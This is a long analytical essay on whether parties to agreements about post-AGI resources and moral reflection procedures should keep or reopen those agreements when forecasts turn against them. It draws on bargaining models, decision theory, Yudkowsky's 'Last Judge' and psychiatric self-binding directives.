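An even split gives each side 5,000 units, which have a utility of about 3.7. Racing gives the favourite an expected utility of 4*p*, where *p* is its chance of winning, so it does better by racing when *p* is above about 92.5%. Some deal is possible unless the favourite is certain to win, but at 99% it will insist on more than nine tenths of the total.

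Forethought shows that waiting for new information can only reduce the gain on average, even though some news might increase it by moving the odds back towards even. If both sides expected tomorrow's estimate of *p* to be higher than today's, they would already have raised today's, so the expected change in the estimate is zero. But the gain falls faster as the odds become more lopsided, so a move towards certainty reduces the gain by more than an equal move towards even odds increases it. Suppose the favourite's chance is 90% and tomorrow's news is equally likely to change it to 81% or to 99%. The gain would become about 8,256 or 879, which average about 4,568, well below the 6,016 available today.

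The favourite may still want to wait, because news makes its chances more extreme, which on average raises the guaranteed amount it would demand to give up racing. The weaker side stands to lose most from delay, and it can offer the favourite a larger share to sign now. According to Forethought, both sides then do better than if they had waited, because they split the gain that delay would have destroyed.

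These results depend on how much the parties dislike risk. A country that valued every unit equally would consider the even gamble worth 5,000.5 units, slightly more than half of the total, and would have no reason to sign. This matters because some moral groups, such as total utilitarians, want as many resources as possible and may care little about the risk of getting none. The model also assumes that the two sides agree about the odds, but each may well think it is ahead.

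Forethought mainly discusses when to sign, but the same numbers can be used to work out who will want to leave afterwards. A party wants to leave once its fallback is worth more than the agreement. Suppose the two countries agree on an even split at even odds, and then learn that one of them has a 95% chance of winning a race. That country now prefers racing, because the forecast improves its fallback while its agreed share stays at 5,000 units. Here the party with good news wants to leave, whereas in the moral agreement it was the party with bad news, because a forecast that the deliberation will go against C makes the agreement worth less to C without changing C's fallback.

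A reader of the short version, Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, thought it dangerous to assume that anyone would honour such deals, because powerful parties have so often broken them. (Forethought has some ideas about enforcement, which matter most when one party could win alone.)

### A bet on the moral answer

Another of Forethought's examples is closer to a reflection procedure, because the parties bet on the moral conclusion itself. Ava thinks resources would do a hundred times more good if a "totalist" view, such as total utilitarianism, is correct. Ben values resources equally in either case. Both put the chance that the view is correct at 10%, and each will have 50 units of resources either way. Ben promises Ava all 50 of his units if the view proves correct, and she promises him 6 of hers if it does not. An AI system that both trust could decide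 whether the view is correct.

Ava's expected score rises from 545 to about 1,040, and Ben's from 50 to 50.4. Both gain, but Ben gains so little that slightly bad news can change his mind. With *W* = 56, *L* = 0 and *f* = 50, the formula from the two-group example shows that he wants to leave once his chance of losing goes above 6/56, or about 10.7%. That chance was 10% when he signed. Ava, by contrast, wants to keep the deal until she is almost certain that the totalist view is wrong.

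A deal can therefore create a large total gain and still be very fragile if one party gets hardly any of it. Ava could give Ben a bigger margin by promising him more than 6 units. At 20 units, his threshold would rise to 20/70, or about 29%, and she would still gain a great deal.

### Is this time inconsistency?

A plan is time-inconsistent when it was best at the time someone made it, but they no longer want to follow it when the time comes. A group that signs an agreement and later wants to leave seems to fit this description, but groups can get into this position in different ways, which call for different remedies.

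The classic account is the economist Robert Strotz's *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955), which concerns people who value rewards less the further off they are. If the value falls by the same percentage for each day of delay, their choices stay consistent. Any other pattern can produce reversals. Suppose someone values a reward *D* days away at its amount divided by (1 + *D*), and can have either £100 in ten days or £150 in twelve. Today the £100 is worth 100/11, or about 9.1, and the £150 is worth 150/13, or about 11.5, so they plan to wait for the larger sum. On the tenth day the £100 is worth 100 and the £150 only 50, so they take the £100. They have learned nothing new, and their preference has changed only because the £100 is now close.

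People had noticed such behaviour before Strotz. *"Eyes Open" Self Control* mentions the economist Alfred Marshall's observation that poor people bought coal or alcohol in small amounts, although buying in bulk was cheaper, to avoid keeping a stock at home. Strotz was the first to trace the need for such precautions to how people discount the future.

In 1977 the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described a kind of time inconsistency that does not depend on impatience. Suppose a government wants to keep people from building houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it will never pay for flood defences there. If people believed this, they would build elsewhere. But they know that once the houses are built, the government's best course will be to protect them, so they build there anyway. The plan fails even though the government's values never change, because the plan was useful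 only for influencing where people built, and it has no use once they have built.

A forecast changes what a group knows, but not its values or its patience. For someone who faces only chance, learning something new should not cause this kind of trouble. In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz states the principle one would expect to hold. If a person's basic desires stay fixed, and the person updates beliefs in the standard way and knows all this in advance, then a plan that is rational to choose is also rational to carry out. For example, someone who plans to take an umbrella only if rain is forecast can consistently leave it at home when the forecast is dry.

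Each of the two groups could have made a conditional plan of this kind, either to stay whatever the forecast or to leave if it is forecast to lose. If the forecast is accurate, a group's average score is as follows.

| | Other group always stays | Other group leaves if it will lose |
|---|---|---|
| Always stay | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Leave if it will lose | 0.65 | 0.40 |

A group gets 0.05 more by planning to leave, whatever the other group does. But if both plan to leave, each gets 0.40 instead of the 0.60 it would get if neither did. These two facts make the choice a prisoner's dilemma. Without a forecast there is no dilemma, because neither group knows when to leave.

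The losing group is therefore not inconsistent in Strotz's sense, because its best plan was always to leave if it was going to lose, provided the other group could be relied on to stay. Its position is more like that of Kydland and Prescott's government. It wanted the other group to believe that it would stay, and it no longer needs that belief now that the other group has signed. This affects what a remedy has to achieve, because each group mainly wants protection from the other and accepts a restriction on itself in return, whereas Strotz's spender wants protection from a later self.

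### The mother and the second toss

A loser may also argue that fairness requires another try. *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (Machina, 1989) discusses a case of this kind. A mother has one treat that she can't divide between her two children. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than simply hand it to either. The daughter wins the toss. The son then argues that his mother should toss again, because she prefers tossing a coin to giving his sister the treat outright, which is what she is about to do.

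If the mother agrees to toss again, the daughter can make the same argument every time she loses, and nobody ever gets the treat. If the mother refuses, she seems to be ignoring her own preference.

The son assumes that only what can still happen should affect the mother's choice. Decision theorists call this assumption consequentialism, which is narrower than the moral theory of the same name. Machina rejected it. *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences* (1990) quotes him as saying that arguments that people like the mother must be inconsistent "implicitly invoke the additional assumption" of consequentialism. The mother can reply that the son has already had his chance, and that this still matters even though it is in the past.

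In *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, Bradley and Stefánsson suggest that having a chance at a good is worth something in itself, and that a half chance is worth more than half as much as the good. A mother who tosses a coin once to decide whether her son or her daughter gets a good gives each child a half chance. If she would toss again only when the son loses, his overall chance is 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4 and his sister's is 1/4. The second toss looks fair to someone who forgets the first, but it makes the whole arrangement unfair.

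The same holds for a group that demands a second inquiry after a forecast that it will lose the first. If only one group could demand a rerun, and the rerun was again equally likely to favour either, that group would expect 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.75 and the other only 0.45. If both could demand a rerun whenever they were losing, the procedure might never reach a result.

Machina's case leaves out the main difficulty, which is that groups that agree on a reflection procedure may have no impartial party who can enforce the result, and the loser may be able to walk out. In his case, the mother holds the treat and is impartial between the children, so she has good reason to stand by the toss, and the son has to accept her decision. Bradley and Stefánsson's argument shows that the winner can fairly refuse a second toss, but it gives the loser a reason to stay only if the loser cares about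 having had a fair chance as well as about the result.

### Would a rational party stay?

Some philosophers think that a rational party would stay even if it cared only about its own score. Bradley and Stefánsson distinguish three ways of making choices over time. Myopic groups choose whatever looks best at each moment. They sign because 0.6 is better than 0.4, but then the loser leaves and both get 0.4. Sophisticated groups predict what they will do later and treat it as fixed when they plan. They foresee that the loser will leave, so they don't sign, and also get 0.4. Resolute groups make the best plan at the start and follow it, so they stay and average 0.6.

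The philosopher Edward McClennen defended resolute choice on the grounds that resolute choosers do better by their own standards and don't have to spend money, as others do, on guards, deposits and other means of binding themselves. If being rational means serving one's own ends well, it seems odd that being rational would leave both groups with 0.4.

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier made a similar case about dealings between people. A "constrained maximiser" keeps agreements with partners who are likely to keep them too, as long as everyone does better than they would without cooperation. A "straightforward maximiser" breaks an agreement whenever that pays. Gauthier thought people could judge one another's intentions better than by guessing, though not perfectly.

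In the two-group example they would not have to do much better. Suppose a group plans to leave if it is going to lose, and its partner detects this with probability *d* and refuses to sign, which leaves the group with 0.4. If the partner is fooled and always stays, the group averages 0.65. Its expected payoff is therefore 0.4*d* + 0.65(1 − *d*). A group that will stay, and whose partner recognises this, gets 0.6, so a group does better by being honest once *d* is above 0.2. The temptation to cheat is small here because leaving gains the loser only 0.1. With a better fallback, or with more skilful liars, the partner would need to be harder to fool.

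Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, goes further. An updateless party follows the policy that would have been best from its standpoint before it learned anything, even when it now knows that doing so will leave it worse off. In a thought experiment by Vladimir Nesov, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks you for $100. On heads, it gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. The coin has landed on tails. Paying now gets you nothing, but an updateless person pays because, before the toss, a policy of paying was worth an average of $4,950. A losing group that stays in the agreement is in a similar position, because it accepts a loss for the sake of a benefit it would have received had the procedure gone the other way.

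But under this theory, a party does not always have reason to keep an agreement. If the other group would stay no matter what, the best policy to choose in advance is to leave when losing, which averages 0.65. An updateless group has reason to stay only if the other group's conduct depends on what it expects the updateless group to do. Similarly, Gauthier's constrained maximiser need not keep agreements with partners who are likely to cheat. Neither theory gives parties a reason to keep an agreement if they cannot predict each other's conduct at all.

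The usual objection is that these arguments show the value of being the kind of party that stays, not that staying is rational now. The losing group has already received whatever trust its reputation could win, and it can now get 0.4 by leaving or 0.3 by staying. Similarly, someone might be wise to take a pill that made them unable to break promises, even though keeping a particular promise could later be against their interest.

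Defenders of the agreement often answer with a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A driver finds you stranded in the desert and will take you to town only if he can tell that you will keep a promise to pay him when you get there. He leaves people to die if they would refuse to pay once they were safe. Paying looks reasonable even after the rescue, perhaps because you are still far better off than if you had never made the promise. The losing group, however, is worse off than if it had never signed, since it gets 0.3 by staying and would have had 0.4 without the agreement. If a party should keep a plan only while the plan leaves it no worse off than having no plan, then you should pay the driver, but the losing group should leave the agreement. To justify staying, the group has to count the 0.9 it might have had, even though it now knows it won't get it.

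Bradley and Stefánsson accept resoluteness only in some cases. They defend it for the mother, because the fair chances she gave her children remain a benefit that she would destroy by going back on the toss. They do not defend it for people who simply prefer known odds to unknown ones, and who learn something that changes which of their options has known odds. Those people would have to ignore what they have learned to stick to their original plan, and would gain nothing lasting by doing so. A group that values fair treatment for its own sake resembles the mother, but a group that only wants its own values to prevail gets no benefit from a past chance of winning once that chance has gone.

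A moral inquiry also makes it harder to say what the original plan was. An updateless party defers to what it believed at the start, but it entered the procedure because it thought those beliefs might be mistaken. If it later finds that the deliberators relied on a false claim, or that its own idea of a good procedure was confused, following the old plan would preserve the mistake. The party could respond to such discoveries but not to the mere news that it is losing. But a forecast often brings both at once, and a party that is about to lose will easily believe that the procedure is at fault.

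## When is reopening the agreement justified?

Unlike someone who loses a bet on a horse, a group that loses a moral dispute usually thinks the wrong side won. Suppose group C believes that the future must keep a place for biological humans, and a forecast shows that the public deliberation will conclude otherwise. C expects a result that is bad for C and also, in its view, mistaken. When C asks to reopen the agreement, it may be reporting a real error, but it also stands to gain if the others believe it. The others can't tell from the request alone whether C is trying to correct an error or protect its own interests, and C may not know either.

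### What a bad forecast is evidence of

C can conclude that its own values need revising if it trusts the procedure, or that a procedure with such a result must be faulty if it is very sure of its values. People reason in both ways about ordinary instruments such as calculators. They assume a calculator is probably right when it gives a surprising answer to a long multiplication, but conclude that it is broken when it gives 5 for two plus two.

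Usually C should do some of both. Suppose it thinks the procedure is 80% likely to be sound. A sound procedure gets a yes-or-no moral question right 95% of the time, and a faulty one does no better than a coin toss. Before the forecast, C gave the conclusion a 10% chance of being right. If the forecast is accurate, C has to compare four possibilities:

- The procedure is sound and the conclusion right: 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.076.
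- The procedure is sound but the conclusion wrong: 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.036.
- The procedure is faulty but the conclusion right: 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.010.
- The procedure is faulty and the conclusion wrong: 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.090.

These add up to 0.212. The conclusion is right in 0.086 of that total, or 41%, and the procedure is sound in 0.112, or 53%. The table shows the same calculation for groups with other starting views, all of which began with 80% trust in the procedure.

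| Chance that the conclusion is right, before the forecast | The same chance, after the forecast | Chance that the procedure is sound, after the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 98% | 87% |
| 10% | 41% | 53% |
| 1% | 6% | 32% |

Groups that agreed about the procedure when they signed now disagree about it, though none has been dishonest or careless. The likely winners trust it more than before. The group that was 99% sure the conclusion was wrong hardly changes its moral view and mostly loses trust in the procedure. A group that was completely certain would learn nothing about morality from any result.

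C should also consider that the forecast may be wrong. When six language models simulated the Korean nuclear panel's debate, all of them predicted the wrong winner. If a weak simulation produces a shocking forecast, C has more reason to doubt the simulation than the deliberation.

C can learn more by looking at how the deliberators reached their conclusion. It has reason to revise its values if it can follow their argument and finds that its old view depended on a factual mistake, or if separate inquiries with different starting points reach the same conclusion. It has reason to blame the procedure if the deliberators relied on a false claim, if the order of the speakers changed the result, or if the same methods of persuasion could have led people to any conclusion.

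*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) suggests measuring a conclusion's distance by how hard it would be to explain to the person whose wishes it is meant to express. At a short distance, the person would readily agree once it was explained. At a medium distance, the conclusion would seem obvious only after long education and argument. At a long distance, the person would find it incomprehensible. Yudkowsky would give incomprehensible advice much more weight as a warning than as an instruction to do something specific. This would help C if the deliberation told everyone to replace humanity for reasons nobody could follow, but not much if it only told them to stop doing something.

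C can also comply and go on disagreeing, as people do when they lose a vote. This requires neither revised values nor a faulty procedure. Yudkowsky writes that the output of his own procedure would have no moral authority, and that he would not be under the slightest obligation to change his opinions to match it. C likewise promised to act on the result without promising to believe it. C knew when it signed that it might think the result wrong, so disagreement alone cannot justify reopening the agreement.

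### Does a procedure have authority of its own?

The winners may reply that C would accept the conclusion if it thought for long enough, so C's present objection doesn't count. This reply draws on idealising subjectivism, the metaethical view that what is valuable for a person is whatever an idealised version of that person would value.

Critics of this view ask which idealised version of a person it refers to. Full information doesn't settle the question, because a fully informed person still has to decide which conflicting intuitions to give up. The person's present preferences about how to reflect may not settle it either, since they may conflict or be mistaken. Asking which method the idealised person would choose is circular, because we first need a method for producing that person.

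People's approval of a method after they have gone through it isn't enough reason to trust it. Suppose everyone who spends a year at a certain monastery leaves convinced that monastic life is best, and grateful for the year. Brainwashing could produce the same gratitude. If you learn that you would leave convinced too, you know what the monastery does to people, but you still have to decide whether to trust it.

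According to this argument, a procedure has authority over a person's values only if that person chooses to grant it. C therefore makes no mistake just by rejecting a conclusion it would later accept. How much a group risks by deferring to the procedure also depends on how settled its values are. A group that is unsure what it values mostly stands to gain, while one with firm convictions may give up something it cares about for a result that a slightly different procedure would not have reached.

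The argument is weaker if there are moral truths independent of what anyone thinks, because a procedure could then be a good guide to them whether or not C endorsed it. The argument also doesn't affect C's promise. A and B gave up other options because C signed, so they would have a complaint if C left, even if the deliberation produced no moral insight. If C could withdraw its endorsement whenever it disliked a result, its signature would have given them nothing.

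### The last judge

Yudkowsky worried that an AI system built to carry out people's extrapolated wishes might work as designed and still harm them. One safeguard he considered was a "Last Judge", a person chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness. The judge would look at the predicted outcome before it became irreversible and answer only yes or no.

The judge is there for disasters that nobody knew how to rule out. Yudkowsky accepts, for instance, that the extrapolated wishes of 80% of humanity might disenfranchise the other 20%. He would not write a bill of rights into the system to prevent this, because he expects that at least three of any ten rights he wrote down would be wrong. The minority would therefore depend on the judge for protection.

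Reopening the agreement risks letting people's current moral views block a better future. Yudkowsky imagines Americans of 1800 looking at America in 2000. Abolitionists might be glad that slavery had ended, but most would recoil from interracial marriage, and some might wonder whether abolition was a good idea if it led there. He thinks even a very good future is certain to contain something that would horrify people today. A judge who vetoes whatever is horrifying will block moral progress, but one who is too ready to blame the horror on the limits of present views may allow a catastrophe.

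Yudkowsky restricts the judge to yes or no because he thinks nobody should redirect the system towards their own preferences. He writes, "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." But a judge who can keep rejecting results until they get one they like can still steer the outcome. Yudkowsky would allow the programmers about three attempts, and he calls it gerrymandering to search through acceptable designs for one that suits oneself. Even three attempts give a biased judge a lot of power. If each attempt is equally likely to favour either of two groups, the judge's preferred group wins at least one of the three with probability 1 − (1/2)<sup>3</sup>, or 87.5%.

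He also writes that until the system is irrevocably in motion, a veto leaves humanity no worse off than before. This is less reassuring to rival groups. In the earlier two-group example, a veto has the same effect as a collapse, so the group that would have lost gains a little and the group that would have won loses a lot. Both groups therefore have a strong reason to fight over who becomes the judge.

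*The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI*, an online essay, describes several ways an off switch could fail. The switch might not work, or reckless people might remove it because they were sure their goal for the system was correct. A careful team might disable the switch after it had stopped them several times, if they thought it was malfunctioning and feared a rival would launch something worse.

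The essay mainly discusses giving the switch to an extrapolated version of a person, who would understand the outcome better than the original does. In its main example, the designers try to extrapolate a man named Steve, but they misunderstand what a human mind is. The mind they produce knows that it doesn't really derive from a human, and so feels unable to veto something that humans have started. It approves an outcome that Steve would have rejected had he understood it. If the designers make the same mistake in the procedure and in the judge, the judge may be unable to detect it. They might try to prevent this by requiring the judge to approve of the method that created it, but this would exclude the judges who could see its flaws.

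### Agreeing only to what one could honour

Rawls thought people should consider the worst case before they agree, and should not agree to principles they could not honour in it. He called the difficulty of keeping an agreement that has turned out badly for oneself the "strains of commitment". His parties choose once and can't renegotiate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is part of why he thought they should avoid any arrangement with outcomes they could not accept and live with. It also reports his view that a conception of justice could not last if it required many reasonable people to change their conscientious religious or philosophical convictions to satisfy a majority's beliefs. A reflection procedure may require such changes.

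C should therefore have asked whether it would keep its word if its score turned out to be 15, as well as whether an average score of 65 was attractive. If it would not, A and B could not rely on its promise in the one case where they needed it, and C should have refused to sign without some guaranteed minimum. The parties could have excluded certain conclusions or reserved some resources for each group. Forethought suggests letting nobody commit more than, say, 10% of their eventual claim on future resources, which limits what anyone can lose through a bad decision. A group that could have asked for such protection but didn't has a weaker case for reopening the agreement later.

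But exclusions add up. If each group rules out 40% of the possible conclusions, and their choices are unrelated, three groups leave 22% of the conclusions open and ten groups leave 0.6%. Each group also has reason to exaggerate what it could not bear, because nobody can check and a long list of exclusions tilts the procedure its way. And nobody can list everything that a long moral inquiry might conclude, so some results will be intolerable in ways that no party foresaw. (The game theorist Ken Binmore applies the strains of commitment more strictly still, to agreements that nobody can enforce.)

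### Disagreement among impartial parties

The fact that C is losing doesn't show that its objection is insincere, because C might have raised the same objection in complete ignorance. Muldoon, Lisciandra and colleagues (2014) argue in *Disagreement behind the veil of ignorance* that hiding people's positions from them removes disagreements that come from self-interest, but that deeper ones remain and take a different form. Rawls also expected impartial people to go on disagreeing about morality and religion, because their experiences differ and their judgement is limited.

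Muldoon and colleagues propose using consensus models to deal with such disagreements. In a common model, each party gives some weight to the others' opinions and repeatedly replaces its own opinion with the weighted average. Suppose parties A and B rate the seriousness of faults from 0 to 100. A would stop the procedure only for a fault of 90 or more, while B thinks 30 is enough. A gives its own opinion a weight of 0.8 and B's 0.2, and B gives its own 0.6 and A's 0.4. After one round, their thresholds are 78 and 54. After two, they are 73.2 and 63.6, and with further rounds both approach 70.

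This works because each party respects the other's judgement to some degree. If B gives A's opinion no weight, B stays at 30 and A gradually moves to 30. The method therefore favours stubborn parties, so a party that knows the method in advance has reason to overstate its certainty. The parties would do better to define a serious fault at signing, when none of them knows which threshold will help it.

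### Would the party object if it were winning?

A natural test of C's sincerity is whether it would have raised the same objection if the forecast had been in its favour. The philosophical article *Veiled Disagreement* proposes a similar test for deciding how far to defer to someone who disagrees with you. It says you should consider all the details of the dispute, but without knowing which side is yours. Likewise, the parties could describe an alleged fault to a panel without revealing the forecast or which group complained. For example, the panel can recognise that it was a fault not to give a third of the deliberators the evidence about animal minds, without knowing whom this hurt.

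It is harder to hide who is making a moral objection, such as a complaint that the deliberators gave too little weight to scripture. Yudkowsky's version of the test deletes people's own names from any advice they give him about what an AI system should do. Someone who wants to own the world must then recommend a general rule, and few general rules would give it to him. But a group can still recommend a rule that names nobody but protects only its own members, such as a rule that no inquiry may overturn a revealed text.

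Another weakness of the test is that losers have much more reason than winners to search for faults, and any long inquiry contains some. Even if an honest winner would accept every objection, the agreement would reopen only when the losing side could afford enough lawyers. Audits on fixed dates would help, as would a rule that parties must lodge objections before any forecast appears. But a group could get round that rule by lodging hundreds of objections and later pursuing only the ones it needed.

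Finally, some good objections fail the test. If a deliberation concludes that C's members have no moral standing, that conclusion is evidence that something went wrong. C might have missed the same error if it had harmed another group, which would reflect badly on C but would not make the procedure any less faulty.

### Was the fault knowable at signing?

Forethought distinguishes ex ante mistakes from ex post regret. People who buy insurance know they may never make a claim. If they never do, they may regret the purchase, but it wasn't a mistake when they made it. By contrast, when the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for shares in the national wealth in the 1990s, most people sold theirs almost at once for trivial sums. They were living through hyperinflation and knew little about shares. Many of them probably misjudged what they were giving up, and someone could have shown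 this at the time.

Forethought suggests that the parties could void a deal if it becomes clear that one of them seriously misjudged the terms, given what was knowable when they signed. Courts already release people from contracts on grounds such as duress, mistake and extreme unfairness, but poor judgement alone isn't enough. Forethought would consider broader grounds for deals about the far future, because people may soon understand much better what they agreed to.

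By this standard, C can't reopen the agreement merely because it expected 65 and will get 15. It might have a case if, under the published rules, nearly all the deliberators came from regions where A and B were popular, and C had failed to see what that meant. A and B would answer that C should have read the rules. C could have found the fault beforehand, which supports both its claim that it made a mistake and A and B's claim that it accepted the risk.

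The standard also handles moral discoveries poorly. Suppose that after 50 years the inquiry shows that all the groups had misunderstood consciousness, and that the terms make no sense without the old idea. Nobody could have known this at signing, so nobody made an ex ante mistake, and the terms would stand. Yet a reflection procedure exists to make such discoveries. If the parties widen the standard to cover whatever a wiser person would have noticed, a loser can describe almost any disappointment as a failure of wisdom at signing. Forethought mentions that a society might apply new protections retroactively. Its lawmakers would then know whom they were helping, and the constitutional ban on retroactive punishment prevents that kind of knowledge from shaping criminal law.

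### Who decides?

If the parties vote on whether a fault is serious, the winners will tend to deny it. If C decides, it will nearly always find one. An outside judge can be more impartial but will still make errors, and these matter more when real faults are rare. Suppose one procedure in ten has a serious fault, and the judge recognises 80% of these faults but wrongly condemns 10% of sound procedures. Out of 100 procedures, the judge will condemn 8 faulty ones and 9 sound ones.

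Forethought proposes that the parties agree to void their deal if a particular future AI model judges it badly conceived. A model may have fewer personal ties than a human judge, and the parties can test it beforehand. But whoever trains the model or words the question can influence the answer, and a party with access to the model can privately try out versions of its complaint until one succeeds. If the agreed procedure for settling moral questions is an AI-run inquiry, a judge built in a similar way may miss the same errors.

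A party can also exploit a judge's errors by complaining repeatedly. If each baseless complaint has a 5% chance of success, a party that makes 20 unrelated ones has a 64% chance of winning at least one. A limit of three complaints per party reduces this to 14%.

The parties could also require a deposit that the complainant forfeits if the judge rejects the complaint. In the two-group example, the loser gets 0.3 if the result stands and expects 0.6 from a new inquiry, so a successful complaint is worth 0.3. With a deposit worth 0.1, a complaint with a 5% chance of success leaves the loser 0.08 worse off on average, while one with an 80% chance leaves it 0.22 better off, so the deposit discourages only the weak complaint. It is less likely to deter weak complaints from a group that expects an atrocity, because the group may pay almost anything for a small chance of preventing it. A poor group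 might be unable to afford the deposit even when its complaint is sound.

### Should amendments take effect only after a delay?

The parties could delay changes to the procedure, as the Twenty-Seventh Amendment delays changes to congressional pay, by applying them only to stages that begin at least ten years later. If forecasts don't reach that far, a group that proposes a change can't tell whether the change will benefit it. Constitutions often go further and make certain rules harder to change than ordinary law.

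Delaying when amendments take effect works best if the procedure will make many decisions. If it will make only one decision, in five years, an amendment that takes effect in ten is useless, while one that takes effect next month helps a group that everyone can identify. A real fault in the procedure also keeps doing damage during the delay. The winners can exploit the delay by agreeing to every amendment and carrying out the result before any of them takes effect. If the parties prevent this by suspending the procedure until each amendment takes effect, a loser can keep the procedure suspended indefinitely by proposing one amendment after another.

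Yudkowsky's distinction between an off switch and a steering wheel suggests a compromise: a judge who finds a serious fault can halt the procedure at once, but the parties can change its terms only after a delay. However, a halt favors any group whose prospects without the agreement are improving, perhaps because it is arming or its economy is growing fastest. Such a group gains from every year of waiting, so it has reason to look for faults.

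Forethought also considers agreements that expire. The parties might settle only the use of resources likely to matter within 20 years, and promise to negotiate again near the end of that time. The countries that signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959 allowed for a review three decades later, in part because nobody could yet tell what the continent's resources would be worth. An expiry date gives a loser a legitimate chance to reopen the terms without proving a fault. But every party knows the date and can spend the years before it building strength. If one of them is much stronger by then, the new terms will reflect its power, and the others will have lost much of what they gained by agreeing in ignorance.

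## What do Ulysses contracts show about binding a later self?

A Ulysses contract is an arrangement by which a person binds their later self, expecting that self to want something different. Unlike an expiry date, which gives a disappointed party a chance to reopen the terms, it removes that chance. The name comes from Homer's *Odyssey*, in which Ulysses (Odysseus in Greek) wants to hear the Sirens, whose singing lures sailors to their deaths. He plugs his crew's ears with wax and has them tie him to the mast and row on, however much he begs them to let him go. On this model, group C should have bound itself in a similar way before the forecast arrived, so that it could hear bad news without being able to leave the agreement.

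### Ulysses at the mast

The political theorist Jon Elster made the story a standard example in the study of rational choice. The philosopher Verbeek (2007) reports that Elster defines committing oneself as doing something now that removes options one would otherwise have later. The rope removes Ulysses' option to make for the Sirens, so he can only sail home, but it doesn't change what he will want when he hears the song.

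Elster thinks Ulysses needs the rope because of what he takes a preference to be. On his view, a person prefers one thing to another if and only if they choose it when offered both. Nobody can then choose against their preference of the moment, so if Ulysses comes to prefer the Sirens and is free to go to them, he will. (Defenders of resolute choice would reply that he could simply stick to his plan.)

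In *Ulysses unbound*, Elster (2000) argues that people are sometimes better off with fewer options or less knowledge. In the story, the rope stops Ulysses from going to the Sirens, and the wax stops his crew from hearing their song. Sealing a forecast works like the wax, because it keeps the parties from learning the likely outcome. If forecasts are likely to leak, the parties need something more like the rope, which would limit their ability to back out.

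Pelc (2026), in *Ulysses Unbound*, an essay that shares its title with Elster's book, asks how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. Normally a captain's later order replaces his earlier one. But when Ulysses gave the first order, he foresaw what the song would do to him, and it will stop affecting him once the ship is out of earshot. He also judged better before he heard it, even by his own standards, because he wanted to get home and will want to again afterwards. The crew can obey his first order and ignore his second because they can't hear the song and have no wish to turn the ship.

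If any of this were untrue, the crew would have less reason to ignore him. If Ulysses can see from the mast that the ship is heading for a reef, a crew that ignores everything he shouts will hit it. Similarly, if C's partners ignore all its complaints about the procedure, they may miss a real fault that C has noticed.

### Patients who consent in advance

Some psychiatric patients make arrangements like Ulysses's. A person with bipolar disorder may be well for long periods and then have an episode of mania or severe depression in which she refuses treatment she would otherwise want. In a self-binding directive, she consents in advance to compulsory treatment during a future episode and tells her doctors to overrule her refusal.

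The Netherlands has regulated such directives by law since 2008, and since 2020 it has done so under a new act on compulsory mental health care. *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, a comparison of three European countries, summarises the system. A patient aged 16 or over writes the directive with the professional who treats her, and an independent physician confirms that she has the mental capacity to do so. The directive describes the circumstances in which doctors must treat her against her will and the treatment they should give. It also sets a maximum duration and the conditions under which they must stop.

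When those circumstances arise, her doctors still need legal authorisation. According to *Autonomy and compulsory care in the Netherlands*, before authorising compulsory care a judge must normally find that the patient has a mental disorder, that it creates a risk of harm, and that the proposed treatment is a proportionate last resort. A directive can help doctors act sooner. One psychiatrist interviewed by van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023) had a patient whose directive listed warning signs that would appear before he met the usual standard of harm. But authorisation can take more than four weeks, which defeats much of the purpose of acting early.

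Dutch law also lets the patient change her mind. The health lawyer Slabbers explains in *De Wet verplichte geestelijke gezondheidszorg* that she can amend or withdraw the directive as long as she has mental capacity at the time. The directive therefore binds her only when she is too ill to decide.

Suppose that enforcing a patient's directive does her 10 units of good if she refuses treatment because of her illness, but 30 units of harm if she has a good new reason to refuse. On average, enforcing it benefits her only if her doctors are more than 75% sure that the illness explains her refusal. An assessment of her capacity can sometimes make them that sure. Without one, her change of mind is only weak evidence that she is refusing because of her illness, since people also change their minds for good reasons.

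### What patients think of being bound

In *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021) analysed a survey that the charity Bipolar UK emailed to 20,134 people in 2017. About 5.6% completed it, and 932 people with bipolar disorder gave usable answers. Of these, 77% thought it was a good idea to let people have their care plan followed even if they no longer agreed with it during an episode, 13% were undecided and 10% were against.

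The researchers also analysed the reasons that 565 of the respondents gave. In this group, 82% favoured binding, and 89% of those in favour said that illness distorts their thinking. Many described a clear change in their state of mind, which they knew from earlier episodes. Supporters were more likely than opponents to have been detained under mental health law (36% compared with 25%).

The results probably overstate support, because few people replied and the question began by saying that some people think such a statement is a good idea. Of the 65 who rejected binding, 26 said that what they think when unwell can still be valid, an objection that a larger survey would not remove. One enjoyed being manic, found it productive, and expected never to convince a psychiatrist of this. For that person, the directive would enforce one side of a disagreement about how to live.

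Gergel and colleagues discuss a proposal that would let doctors enforce a directive even if the patient still had capacity, and call it the most controversial of the alternatives. Most respondents, including opponents, seemed to assume that doctors would act only once the patient had lost capacity. Group C has not lost capacity, so only the controversial proposal would apply to it.

Van Melle and colleagues describe their study as the first of people with experience of legally enforceable directives. They interviewed seven Dutch patients, thirteen professionals and one policy expert. Most thought the directives gave patients more control, and several said drawing one up had improved relations between patients and staff. A directive could also make compulsion unnecessary by reminding patients what they had wanted when well and persuading them to accept treatment. But interviewees found it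 hard to decide when an episode was serious enough to activate a directive, and said professionals did not always follow the instructions. The researchers recruited the professionals through psychiatrists who had used directives, and the patients through those professionals, so people with bad experiences may be missing.

Few Dutch patients are treated under a self-binding directive. The *Ketenmonitor Wvggz* (2024), Dwang in de zorg's monitoring report on the act, counts 15,655 authorisations for compulsory care in 2023. About three a month, or roughly 0.2% of the total, were based on such a directive.

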